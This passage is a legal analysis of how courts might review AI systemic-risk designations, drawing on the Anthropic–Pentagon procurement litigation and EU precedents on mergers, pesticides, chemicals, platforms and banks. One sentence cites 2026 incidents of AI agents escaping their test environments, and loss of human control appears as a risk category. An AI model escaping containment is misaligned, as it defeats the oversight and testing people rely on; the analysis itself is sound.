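On 8 April, Henderson, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. They contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict". They weighed the harms of a delay but did not decide whether the designation was lawful. In September the majority, as quoted by CCIA, again called for "more deference" on national security assessments.

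Lin agreed that the Pentagon deserved deference, but held that even the greatest deference could not justify a designation without some articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. She also held that courts do not defer to the government about what the First Amendment means. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit saw the dispute as mainly about the military's choice of tools, while Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and an attempted boycott, which made the security explanation harder to believe.

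### Where the litigation stands

The section 4713 designation remains in force, so contractors cannot use Claude in work covered by the designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in mid-November.

In California, Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the government from carrying out the unlawful measures. The government had appealed her preliminary injunction in April, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, put that appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A National Law Review article published after the September decision reported no further action in the California case.

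### What carries over to AI risk designations

Both cases concerned what the Pentagon buys. The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit's acceptance of a "clean break" makes most sense when the government is a customer. An agency that designated a model as a systemic risk would be imposing duties on a product that other people want to buy, and it usually could not cite a war as the reason for acting quickly.

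The Pentagon also complained of a different harm. It said that Claude would do too little and that Anthropic might interfere with it, whereas a systemic-risk designation rests on a forecast that a model can do too much. Neither ruling depended on a test of dangerous capabilities or an estimate of misuse, so the rulings offer little guidance on how strong such evidence must be. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would be weak support for deferring to an agency on a virology benchmark.

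A law's definition of systemic risk would also affect the evidence needed to designate an AI model. The government could not show why Anthropic might commit sabotage, as a statute about adversaries required, but it had little left to prove under a statute that covered the restrictions themselves. A law that covered any model with "advanced cyber capabilities" would make a designation similarly easy to defend, while one that covered models "likely to cause" an attack would require evidence about attackers.

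Lin's criticisms of the Pentagon's process would apply to almost any agency under arbitrary-and-capricious review. An agency should finish its analysis before its head announces the result, and the official negotiating with the developer should not write it. The agency should also let the developer respond to its technical claims before deciding, if there is time, because the developer knows how it deploys and updates the model. If officials want to keep using a model they call dangerous, they should explain in the decision why their own use is safe.

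The D.C. Circuit excused some of these faults, but another agency should be cautious about relying on that. Lin's opinion, like the MetLife ruling, does not bind other courts. The D.C. Circuit's opinion binds the federal district judges in Washington, where many developers would sue, but its most important holding is about the word "manipulate" in one procurement statute.

That holding could still matter to a developer whose model an agency has designated as a systemic risk. Designation would probably require the developer to reduce the model's risks, and developers often do that by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Under the majority's reading, such training can count as manipulating the product. If the Pentagon wanted a capability that a regulator had told the developer to suppress, the developer could be excluded from military work for complying. Congress could prevent this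 by stating in a designation statute that safeguards required by law are not a supply chain risk.

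## How EU courts test a forecast, and what precaution adds

No EU court has yet reviewed a decision about how dangerous an AI model is. The closest precedents are cases in which an EU institution restricted something because of what it might do later, such as a merger, an antibiotic, a pesticide or a white pigment. In those cases, the judges looked for a manifest error of assessment. Despite the word "manifest", the error need not be obvious at a glance, and the General Court may spend dozens of paragraphs on a single laboratory study. In practice, the company has to show that the authority's assessment is implausible, not just that another expert would have taken a different view.

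### A merger blocked on a prediction

Tetra Laval owned Tetra Pak, which dominated the market for drinks cartons. In 2001 Tetra Laval took over Sidel, a French maker of machines that blow plastic (PET) bottles, and the Commission prohibited the merger that October.

The Commission's case was a chain of predictions. Producers of juice and milk would move from cartons to plastic bottles. Tetra would then press its carton customers to buy Sidel's machines by tying the products together, undercutting rivals or giving loyalty rebates. By 2005 Sidel would dominate the market for those machines, and Tetra's position in cartons would grow stronger because Sidel would no longer be a potential competitor.

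The General Court annulled the decision in 2002 because it found several of these links weak. The Commission had not properly supported its forecast of how fast producers would switch to plastic, and it had treated machines for juice and milk as a separate product, although buyers could use most of them for other drinks. The Commission appealed, arguing that the court had demanded too much proof and substituted its own view for the Commission's.

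In *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the Commission's appeal and set out the test that EU courts still use. The courts allow the Commission some discretion over economic questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it contains everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion.

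Suppose the Commission designated a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP because it had broken into simulated computer networks during tests. The evidence would be inaccurate if the testers had recorded the wrong model version, and unreliable if repeating the tests gave very different results. It would be incomplete if the Commission had left out the provider's own tests. Even accurate, reliable and complete evidence might not support the conclusion, for instance if the model had broken into small, undefended networks and the Commission inferred that it could take down a power grid.

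The court also said that an authority must consider various chains of cause and effect and work out which are most likely. Tetra's supposed takeover of the machine market lay years ahead and depended on how Tetra would choose to behave, so the links were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish". The judges concluded that this made the quality of the Commission's evidence more important. In the *MetLife* litigation, FSOC argued nearly the opposite, that it should not be expected to project losses because financial panics are so hard to predict.

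The Commission's duty to investigate has limits. Much of the conduct it feared from Tetra would have been illegal, and the General Court criticised it for not assessing how far the law would deter the company. The Court of Justice agreed that the Commission has to consider both the incentives for harmful conduct and the factors that reduce them, including illegality. But it held that the Commission does not have to work out the chance of detection and the likely penalties under every legal system involved, because that would be too speculative. So if a provider pointed out that building a biological weapon is a crime everywhere, the Commission would have to take that into account, but it would not need to estimate how likely each country's police are to catch offenders.

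Tetra had also promised not to behave in some of the ways the Commission feared. The court held that the Commission cannot automatically reject such promises in favour of structural remedies, such as selling part of the business. An AI provider might cite this against the Commission's refusal to count safeguards when it classifies a model. But the analogy is weak, because merger review tests whether the deal would harm competition with the promises in place, whereas the AI Act classifies a model by its capabilities.

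### "More likely than not"

The court in *Tetra Laval* used both "plausible" and "most likely", which left some doubt about how probable the predicted harm has to be. The question came up again after the Commission blocked a merger between two British mobile networks, Three and O2, in 2016. The General Court annulled that decision too, holding that the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition.

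According to the Court of Justice's 2023 press release on the *CK Telecoms* appeal, the General Court was wrong to hold the Commission to a particularly high standard of proof, because the Commission's analysis concerns the future. The law firm White & Case's article on the judgment says the Commission needs a "cogent and consistent body of evidence" that a merger is more likely than not to cause harm.

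The standard of proof is how sure the Commission must be, which is separate from how closely a court checks its work. *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), a post on the competition law blog Chillin'Competition, concluded that the judgment did not depart from *Tetra Laval*. The Commission needs less certainty than the General Court had required, but the judges will examine its evidence as carefully as before.

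The Court of Justice also faulted the General Court for examining the Commission's findings one at a time without then assessing them together. That requirement helps an authority that has several imperfect pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, much as *Ethyl* does in the United States. The Court of Justice agreed with the General Court that judges may interpret a term such as "important competitive force" themselves, even though applying it takes economic analysis. They would presumably also interpret "high-impact capabilities" themselves, and then review with restraint the finding that a particular model has them.

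The "more likely than not" standard suits mergers, where the Commission must either allow or block a deal and either mistake harms consumers. It would work badly for catastrophes. If the Commission had to show that a model would more likely than not contribute to a mass-casualty attack, it could hardly ever designate one, and a model that met the test should not be on sale. EU law applies the precautionary principle to harms that are uncertain but serious.

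### The antibiotic case

Farmers used to feed healthy pigs and poultry small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, which doctors had few other drugs to treat. In December 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin in feed. Nobody had shown that the practice had harmed a patient, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that it posed no immediate risk. Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

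The General Court (then the Court of First Instance) rejected all of Pfizer's claims in *Pfizer* (T-13/99, 2002), according to the case database of UNEP, the UN's environment agency. The judgment remains the fullest account of what the precautionary principle allows and forbids.

An authority may act before harm happens and without conclusive evidence that the risk is real. But it must first carry out a risk assessment, and it may not rely on what the court called "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture without scientific support. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the early case law, quotes the court as saying that the assessment's purpose is "to assess the degree of probability" that a product will harm human health.

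The court left it to scientific experts to assess the danger as thoroughly as they can, with advice that should be excellent, independent and transparent. The political institutions then decide how much risk society should accept. They can't demand zero risk, since nobody can prove that a product is perfectly safe. But they may choose a high level of protection, and the court will not overrule that choice just because it would have accepted more risk.

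The Council could reject its own committee's conclusion because the committee had scientific authority but no political responsibility. But it had to give reasons for disagreeing that were at least as scientifically serious as the committee's. It cited, among other things, a Danish experiment in which resistance had passed between bacteria inside live rats. The committee thought the experiment added little, but the court held that the institutions could reasonably give it more weight.

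In *Alpharma* (T-70/99), the companion to Pfizer's case, the institutions had banned another antibiotic without obtaining the official scientific committee's opinion. The court upheld the ban but held that the institutions may skip the committee only in exceptional circumstances, and only if something else guarantees scientific objectivity.

The AI Act's scientific panel plays a similar role, although the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative without hearing from the panel. *Alpharma* suggests that doing so on a contested technical question would be risky. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission could designate a model even after the panel had advised that the evidence was too thin, but it would have to explain its decision with more than a sentence about the need for caution.

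### Acting before the science is settled

Gowan sold fenarimol, a fungicide for fruit and vegetables. In 2006 the Commission approved it for only 18 months and only on certain crops, because some member states feared that it interfered with hormones. Scientists had not yet agreed how to test for such effects. In *Gowan* (C-77/09, 2010) the Court of Justice upheld the restrictions. It required the Commission to identify the possible harm and to assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the latest international research. When that assessment was inconclusive but real harm was likely if the risk materialised, the Commission could impose objective and non-discriminatory restrictions.

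*Gowan* may be the most useful of these cases for an AI regulator, because evaluators have not agreed how to measure dangerous capabilities either. In that case, disagreement about methods did not stop the Commission from acting, but the Commission had to show that it had looked at the best available evidence.

*Afton* (C-343/09, 2010) is the European counterpart of *Ethyl*. In 2009 Parliament and the Council limited the use of MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese, because of concerns about its health effects. MMT's manufacturer argued that the limits lacked a scientific basis, and pointed out that the Commission's impact assessment had not proposed them. The Court upheld the limits and held that the impact assessment did not bind the legislature. *Afton* is stronger support for the AI Act's own threshold than for a designation, since courts give the legislature more discretion than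 they give the Commission when it applies a law to one company.

Bayer and Syngenta challenged the Commission's restrictions on three neonicotinoids, insecticides used to coat seeds. Two 2012 studies in *Science* had suggested that low doses could harm bees without killing them directly. One found that exposed honeybees often failed to return to the hive, and the other that exposed bumblebee colonies produced far fewer queens. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then identified risks to bees from some uses and gaps in the data on others, and in 2013 the Commission banned the three substances on many crops that attract bees.

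The General Court upheld the restrictions on neonicotinoids in *Bayer CropScience* (T-429/13, 2018), but on the same day it annulled similar limits on another insecticide because the Commission had not assessed their consequences. The Commission had already approved the neonicotinoids, so it had to show that newer knowledge undermined the approval. It did so, although the new studies did not resolve the scientific uncertainty. Bayer lost its appeal (C-499/18 P, 2021). The Court of Justice held that nobody can require an exhaustive risk assessment where the precautionary principle applies, because the principle is meant for cases where the science is incomplete.

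The litigation lasted nearly eight years, and the restrictions stayed in force throughout. Few AI models stay on sale that long, so a provider might win its case only after it had stopped selling the model.

### A pigment and a missing factor

The precautionary principle did not stop the EU courts from annulling the Commission's classification of titanium dioxide, the white pigment in many paints, medicines and toys. This case resembles an AI designation more closely than the pesticide cases do, because the Commission placed a named substance in a category with extra duties rather than banning or approving it.

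France's health agency proposed the classification in 2016. The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment advised that the pigment was a suspected carcinogen when inhaled as a powder. In 2019 the Commission adopted that view for powders containing at least 1% very fine particles. Manufacturers and importers sued.

The dispute concerned a study in which rats had developed lung tumours after inhaling large amounts of the pigment. If the lungs are so full of dust that they can no longer clear it, tumours may be weak evidence about the substance itself. The committee had therefore calculated how full the rats' lungs were, using the density of individual particles. But fine particles clump together with gaps between them, so they take up more space than that density implies. The committee had not allowed for this, which may have made an overloaded lung look acceptable. The General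 Court annulled the classification in 2022 (T-279/20).

France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, recommended in February 2025 that it overturn the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide*. The court upheld the annulment, as reported in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025). It found that the General Court had gone too far by deciding whether the committee had used the appropriate density, which was a scientific question. But the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account, so its result was still correct.

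A court can therefore fault an authority for overlooking clumping, but it cannot decide what density the authority should have used. Suppose evaluators reported that an AI model had doubled novices' success at a laboratory task, but they had given extra time only to the group using the model. The General Court could annul a designation that ignored this difference, but it could not decide that the true improvement was 20% and that 20% is harmless.

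The Commission lost because it had relied on the committee's mistaken opinion. It would also be responsible for mistakes by the scientific panel or an outside testing company, so it needs staff who can read an evaluation critically. The General Court had also found that the pigment lacked the "intrinsic" property of causing cancer that the law required, because any danger came from inhaling too much of it in a particular form. The Court of Justice did not examine that finding. A provider could make a similar argument about a model that is dangerous only when connected to specialised tools, although Annex XIII tells the Commission to consider the tools a model can use.

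### Pesticide rulings of 2025 and 2026

Campaign groups that wanted the Commission to be stricter brought several recent cases. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, describes precaution as an inner limit on the EU institutions' discretion, so it can justify stricter action by an authority but also count against one that does too little.

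The most important ruling concerns cypermethrin, an insecticide. EFSA identified four critical areas of concern in 2018, but the Commission renewed the approval in 2021 with conditions meant to reduce the risks. The campaign group PAN Europe asked the Commission to review that decision, and the Commission refused. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), the court partly annulled the refusal on 18 December 2025 and criticised the General Court for being too lenient with the Commission.

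EFSA and the member state that prepared the first assessment disagreed about whether the tested batches of the insecticide represented what companies would sell. The General Court had accepted the member state's view without explaining why it should prevail over EFSA's. It had also accepted that the conditions would protect insects outside the sprayed fields, although nobody had shown that they were realistic, and had assumed that somebody had assessed the long-term toxicity of the finished product. The Court of Justice held that the precautionary principle does not allow such a product to be presumed harmless, so the Commission could not treat the lack of an examination as evidence of safety. Testing each ingredient separately was not enough either, because ingredients can interact.

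PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026) concludes that the Commission may depart from EFSA's concerns only if it has solid evidence that its conditions work. PAN Europe won the case and has an interest in reading it broadly, but the digest supports the paper's main points.

These holdings apply partly to AI. Testing pesticide batches that differ from the product on sale resembles testing a model version that no customer uses. The point about interacting ingredients supports the argument from *Dyson* for testing a model together with its usual tools. The point about presumptions applies less well. Pesticides are illegal until the Commission approves them, so missing data keep a product off the market. The AI Act lets companies sell models without approval, so the Commission could not designate a model below 10^25 FLOP merely because nobody had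 tested it.

On 19 November 2025 the General Court of the European Union decided three cases about temporary extensions of expiring approvals, including *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025), which was about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. In all three, it held that the Commission may not extend approvals automatically or systematically, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Plant protection products* (2025). In one of the other cases, about a fungicide, the approval had already ended, but the court ruled anyway to stop the same alleged illegality from recurring. A provider whose model was no longer on the market might use that reasoning to argue that the court should still decide its case.

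The campaigners have gained little from winning. By September 2026 the Aurelia foundation was suing again, this time over the Commission's refusal to take a new decision on glyphosate, according to its press release *Glyphosat* (2026).

The second outcome concerned the 2023 decision to renew glyphosate's approval until 2033. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, but EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency disagreed, and the Commission followed them. On 4 November 2026 the General Court rejected a challenge by the group Antidote Europe. European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship* explains that the group had to raise "plausible, that is to say substantial, doubts" in its original request to the Commission and could not introduce new evidence in court. The post strongly criticises these restrictions, which apply to environmental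 groups and would not bind a provider suing over its own designation.

The result still fits the older cases. The Commission had relied on its official agencies, and the group had pointed to another respected body that disagreed. An AI provider that relied on one favourable evaluation to challenge a designation supported by the scientific panel would face much the same difficulty. Agence Europe's *Opposed to re-approval of glyphosate, PAN Europe is bringing case before European* (2024) reported that PAN Europe also planned to sue over the renewal, and Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate* (2026) reported that a French group was still waiting for judgment in its own case at the end of October 2026.

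### Does precaution govern the AI Act?

The AI Act does not mention the precautionary principle, although the EU's pesticide law does. The Act defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and a provider would argue that these words replace precaution with a stricter test. It is hard to call an effect reasonably foreseeable if scientists can only suspect it.

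The provider could add that Article 3(2) of the Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The precautionary principle developed in cases about health, safety and the environment, while systemic risk also covers fundamental rights and society as a whole. No EU court appears to have used the principle to justify a measure against disinformation, for example. Under *Pfizer*, the political institutions choose the acceptable level of risk, and the legislature arguably did so when it wrote the definition and the presumption. On this view, the Commission should not add further caution when it designates a single model.

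The Commission would answer that the courts treat precaution as a general principle that applies even if a law does not mention it. In *Pillbox 38* (C-477/14, 2016), the Court of Justice relied on it to uphold rules on electronic cigarettes in a directive based on the Treaty's internal market power. The AI Act is based mainly on the same power, and Article 1 lists a high level of protection for health and safety among the Act's aims. The Code of Practice also refers to the principle, for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but a code for companies is weak evidence of what the legislature meant.

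The Commission has the better argument for biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and other threats to life, because the courts developed the precautionary principle for these kinds of harm. Its argument is much weaker for discrimination or disinformation. The dispute may matter less than it seems, since *Pfizer* already excludes conjecture, and a harm is usually foreseeable if experts can describe a scientifically supported way it could happen. The dispute matters most for loss of human control, where experts disagree about whether there is such a way. There the Commission would want to invoke *Gowan* and cite the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments.

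The definition of risk may cause the Commission more trouble. A provider could argue that an authority which looked only at capability has not assessed a "risk" as the Act defines it. The Commission would reply that the Act itself links capability to harm, and would probably win. It could still avoid the argument by including a few pages estimating, even roughly, how likely the harm is.

The precautionary principle would be of little use to campaigners if the Commission declined to designate a model they considered dangerous, because the procedure that let PAN Europe and Antidote Europe go to court covers only environmental law.

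### What the Commission would have to prove

A designation under Annex XIII does not depend on the computation presumption, so the Commission would carry the burden of proof. It would most likely have to show, with cogent and consistent evidence, that the model's capabilities more likely than not match those of the most advanced models. This can be tested because it largely concerns what the model can do now. The Commission would also have to show a foreseeable, scientifically supported route to harm, but not that the harm is more likely than not. The court would interpret the definitions itself and review the technical findings for manifest error.

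No court has confirmed this split. *CK Telecoms* interpreted the Merger Regulation, but a provider could argue that its "more likely than not" standard should apply to the whole finding of systemic risk. The Commission could argue that precaution lowers the standard for capability as well, for instance when a provider withholds its test results. A court would probably be reluctant to accept that, because the Act lets the Commission demand information and evaluate the model itself.

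American judges would ask many of the same questions, since *State Farm* and *Tetra Laval* both require an authority to consider the relevant factors and connect its evidence to its conclusion. The two systems treat uncertainty differently. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court gave an agency the most deference at the frontiers of science, while the Court of Justice in *Tetra Laval* required better evidence as the chain of predictions grew longer. But the Commission can rely on precaution as a general principle for at least some harms, while the agency in *Ethyl* needed a precautionary statute. EU law also has no equivalent of the significant-risk finding in the Benzene case, though its ban on hypothetical risks serves some of the same purpose. The two systems might also have treated FSOC's omission differently. Judge Collyer required a vulnerability assessment because FSOC had promised one,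 but under *Pfizer* an authority that relies on precaution has to assess the probability of harm even if it never promised to.

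## How EU courts treat thresholds and attempts to rebut them

The 10^25 FLOP presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, unlike a designation under Annex XIII. EU laws on online platforms and banks also set numerical thresholds that shift the burden to the company. Companies have disputed the count, challenged the law that set the threshold, and argued that they are exceptions, mostly without success.

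### Who has to separate the numbers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In April 2023 the Commission designated Zalando, a German online fashion shop, because it had more than 83 million.

Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers in its Partner Programme. It argued that only the outside sellers made it a "platform" and that only 30 million users a month were exposed to them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* (2025).

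In September 2025, the General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge to its designation as a very large online platform (T-348/23). It held that Zalando was a platform because of its Partner Programme. Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen outside sellers' products, so the Commission could count all 83 million, as Digital Watch's *CJEU confirms Zalando’s status as very large online platform under DSA* explains.

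Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal and that the law applies unevenly without a common counting method. The complaint is fair, since a rival with the same customers and better records might stay below the threshold. But if the Commission had to reconstruct a company's traffic from outside, companies would have a reason to keep poor records.

Suppose an AI provider spent 4 × 10^24 FLOP generating synthetic data for two models and can't show how much of the data went into each. Following *Zalando*, the Commission could probably count all of it toward each model's total. Only the provider has the training logs, so it should keep them separately for each model.

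### Attacking the number itself

Amazon did not dispute its published user figures, which were above 45 million, but argued that the DSA's threshold was unlawful. According to heise online's *Court backs EU*, it invoked rights including the freedom to conduct a business, property, equality before the law, freedom of expression and the protection of confidential data.

The General Court rejected all of Amazon's arguments in November 2025 (T-367/23). It accepted the legislature's assumption that very large platforms can pose risks to society, so the Commission did not need evidence that Amazon's shop itself was dangerous. A commentator quoted by Courthouse News thought the judgment clarified what systemic risk means, because it "focuses on who may be harmed" rather than on whether a platform belongs to a system. The AI Act defines systemic risk separately, but the ruling would still help the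 Commission if a provider argued that the term must mean the collapse of a larger system.

Courts would show the same deference to the legislature if a provider challenged the 10^25 threshold. Arguing that the threshold is out of date would probably not invalidate it, because EU judges assess a measure on the facts and law at the time of its adoption, a rule that the General Court repeated in a 2026 case brought by Meta. Evidence that computation has since become a poor guide to capability would be more useful for rebutting the presumption about a particular model, or for pressing the Commission to change the threshold.

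### Claiming to be the exception

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched position. The DMA presumes each of these from a number:

- impact, from annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, if the company offers the service in three or more member states;
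- gateway status, from 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- entrenchment, from meeting both user numbers three years running.

Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a company can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is, "exceptionally", not a gatekeeper. The Commission may reject these at once if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If they do, it may open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months. Article 52 of the AI Act also uses "sufficiently substantiated" and "exceptionally", so the courts' reading of the DMA matters to AI providers.

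The Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in September 2023. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, and ByteDance accepted in court that it met the thresholds. It argued that the Commission had wrongly dismissed its rebuttal. Among other things, it pointed out that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion and said that its market value came mainly from China. The Commission answered that meeting either the turnover or the market value threshold is enough, and that a company's total value shows what it can afford to do in Europe, such as buying innovative rivals.

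In *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), the EU General Court partly agreed with ByteDance about what evidence counts. It held that the Commission cannot ignore evidence just because it isn't expressed in figures. The evidence must relate directly to one of the presumptions, and the legislature expressly excluded only economic arguments about market definition or efficiency. On entrenchment, the DMA's preamble mentions just one kind of evidence, the number of years for which a company has met the user thresholds. The court noted that if the Commission could consider nothing else, no company could ever rebut the presumption of entrenchment.

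The court rejected ByteDance's argument that raising doubts should be enough to trigger an investigation. It held that a company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question. Requiring conclusive evidence would have been too strict, but the court did not think the Commission had done so, although the Commission's decision asked for "convincing" evidence in one place. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Lawyers Week's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance*, the Commission made some errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but none that affected the lawfulness of the decision.

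ByteDance appealed (C-627/24 P) and argued at the May 2026 hearing that it only needed to call its gatekeeper status into question, not prove it wrong (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). The appeal was still pending on 3 June, when the General Court applied the same standard to Meta's Messenger.

Meta's rebuttal failed in the Messenger ruling, reproduced in kanzlei.biz's *EuG* (2026). Meta said that Messenger carried at most 5% of communications between businesses and consumers in the European Economic Area, but it had calculated the share with a method from competition law without explaining why that method was relevant. It also said that 73% of people use more than one messaging service, but the figure came from Germany alone, in 2021. It produced one piece of evidence for the first time in court, which was too late. The judges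 also took into account that Messenger had millions of business users, far above the DMA's threshold of 10,000.

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises banks it classifies as "significant", which generally includes those with assets above €30 billion. L-Bank, a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, exceeded that threshold but claimed an exemption for "particular circumstances". According to cep's *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, these circumstances must be "specific and factual" and make the classification "inappropriate" in light of the law's objectives. L-Bank argued that German supervision was sufficient because its business was low-risk.

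The General Court rejected this in 2017. *The judgement in the case of L-Bank is unsatisfactory*, from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, reports that the court accepted the ECB's view that L-Bank had not shown that national authorities would supervise it better. So showing that it could do without the stricter regime was not enough. The Court of Justice upheld the classification in 2019 (C-450/17 P). Andersen's *L-Bank Subject to ECB Supervision* expected a pending change in banking law to end the ECB's direct supervision of L-Bank soon.

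Some companies have persuaded the Commission not to designate their services. It accepted that Gmail and Outlook were not important gateways, despite their millions of users, and it closed its investigation into Apple's iMessage without designating it. When Meta cited these decisions, the court replied that the Commission must judge each case on its own circumstances and that Meta had not shown that Messenger's situation was comparable.

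### Disputes about the category

A threshold only matters if the law covers that kind of product, and the Commission lost a case on this point over Facebook Marketplace. Marketplace lets people sell things to one another, and the Commission designated it as a service through which businesses reach consumers. Many of these businesses used personal profiles, so the Commission identified them with a proxy based on Meta's own concept of "power sellers", meaning users with at least 28 listings in a month, 80% of them in one category. It found more than 100,000 such users in each of the previous three years.

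On 31 July 2023 Meta capped listings at 20 a month in most categories, so nobody could be a power seller any more. Meta told the Commission on 3 August that the caps were in force. In its designation decision of 5 September, the Commission called them "future limitations" and added that users within the caps could still be businesses "depending on the factual circumstances".

The General Court annulled this part of the decision. The user thresholds cover the previous three years, but the Commission has to decide whether a service falls in the category based on the facts at the time of its decision. The Commission had not explained why Marketplace still qualified when its own proxy for business users no longer identified any. In court, it argued that a user could still post 240 listings a year in one category, but the decision did not include that argument. Meta gained little from the ruling,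 because the Commission had already withdrawn the Marketplace designation in April 2025.

The same problem could arise with a benchmark. Suppose the Commission treated a certain score as the sign of high-impact capabilities, and the provider then replaced the model with a version that scored lower. The Commission could still classify the new version, but it would have to explain what other evidence showed that it had those capabilities.

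On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive that status. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, up from 120.4 million the previous October. In February, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had called the numerical case "unambiguous" and said the real question was whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. The Commission decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web.

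OpenAI would find it hard to contest that ChatGPT is a search engine under the DSA, which defines one as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites". In its own transparency reports, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

In July 2026, Apple also lost its challenge to the designation of iOS and the App Store. It had argued that some of the duties imposed on gatekeepers were illegal, but the court refused to consider this because those duties were not the legal basis of the designation. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU court dismisses Apple core-service challenge* quotes the judges as finding no "direct legal connection" between the duties and the designation. An AI provider that thinks mandatory testing is unlawful would therefore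 probably have to wait until the Commission enforces it, rather than raise the point by challenging its model's classification.

### From user counts to forecasts

To designate a service under the DSA, the Commission needs little more than a count of its users. It designated Roblox, which had about 46.6 million users, on the same day as ChatGPT, and did not have to show that Roblox was riskier than a site with 44 million, which is below the threshold. Nor did it have to predict what harm ChatGPT would do, because OpenAI must assess the risks itself after the designation. The case law strongly favours the Commission, provided that it identifies the category correctly and explains why.

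The FLOP used in training is also a factual count, so *Zalando* should apply to disputes about the total. But the total is only a proxy for capability and risk, and a weaker one than user numbers in the platform cases. The DSA is meant to protect people who see illegal goods on a platform, so counting users measures exposure to the harm, whereas a large training run does not itself expose anyone to harm. *Amazon* suggests that the courts would still accept the legislature's choice of number, but a provider has much more room than a platform to argue that the number is misleading in its own case.

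*ByteDance* would help such a provider in one respect, because it supports the Commission's broad reading of Article 52(2), which lets providers dispute a model's capabilities. The narrow reading would prevent any provider from rebutting the presumption of capability in this procedure, and the General Court rejected an interpretation of the DMA that would have had the same effect.

The standard of proof is less encouraging for providers. Article 52 doesn't include the DMA's word "manifestly", so a provider could claim that the AI Act is more lenient. The Commission would answer that Article 52(2) requires the provider "to demonstrate" that its model is an exception. It could add that the AI Act has no intermediate investigation, so a provider has to prove its case in full, whereas ByteDance only had to show enough to trigger an investigation. The Commission's argument seems better, and even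 if ByteDance wins its appeal, the ruling might not lower the standard under the AI Act.

The provider's best evidence would be test results for the exact model, compared with those of the most advanced models at the time. If the results clearly showed that the model was less capable, the Commission could hardly reject them by citing the FLOP count, since the dispute is about whether that count reflects the model's capabilities. The provider must also submit the results before the Commission decides. A company that had only forecasts when it notified should submit test results as they become available.

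Evidence of low risk should help AI providers more than it helped L-Bank. L-Bank's low risk did not exempt it from ECB supervision because the test under the banking rules was whether that supervision was inappropriate. Under the AI Act, the test is whether the model presents systemic risk, so evidence of low risk is directly relevant. That evidence would still have to concern the model's own characteristics, because the Commission doesn't count safeguards.

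A designation under Annex XIII is itself a forecast. The Commission could rely on *Zalando* for the few numerical criteria, such as the number of business users, but it has no presumption for the others. If a model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its closeness to the 10^25 threshold would be evidence of capability but would not shift the burden of proof to the provider.

The DMA also lets the Commission designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, but only after a market investigation, which it tries to finish within 12 months. The Commission used this power for Apple's iPadOS in 2024. None of the rulings discussed here concerned such a designation. *Amazon* would be a poor precedent for an Annex XIII decision because the court there deferred to the legislature's general assumption about large platforms, whereas an Annex XIII decision would rest on the Commission's finding about one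 model. To review that finding, the judges would turn to *Tetra Laval* and *Pfizer*.

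## Weighing the costs of designation

A developer that can't dispute an authority's forecast may still argue that designation would do more harm than good. In the United States, whether that argument succeeds depends mainly on the wording of the statute. In the EU, it depends on proportionality, a general principle that applies even when a law does not mention costs.

### When a US statute makes cost relevant

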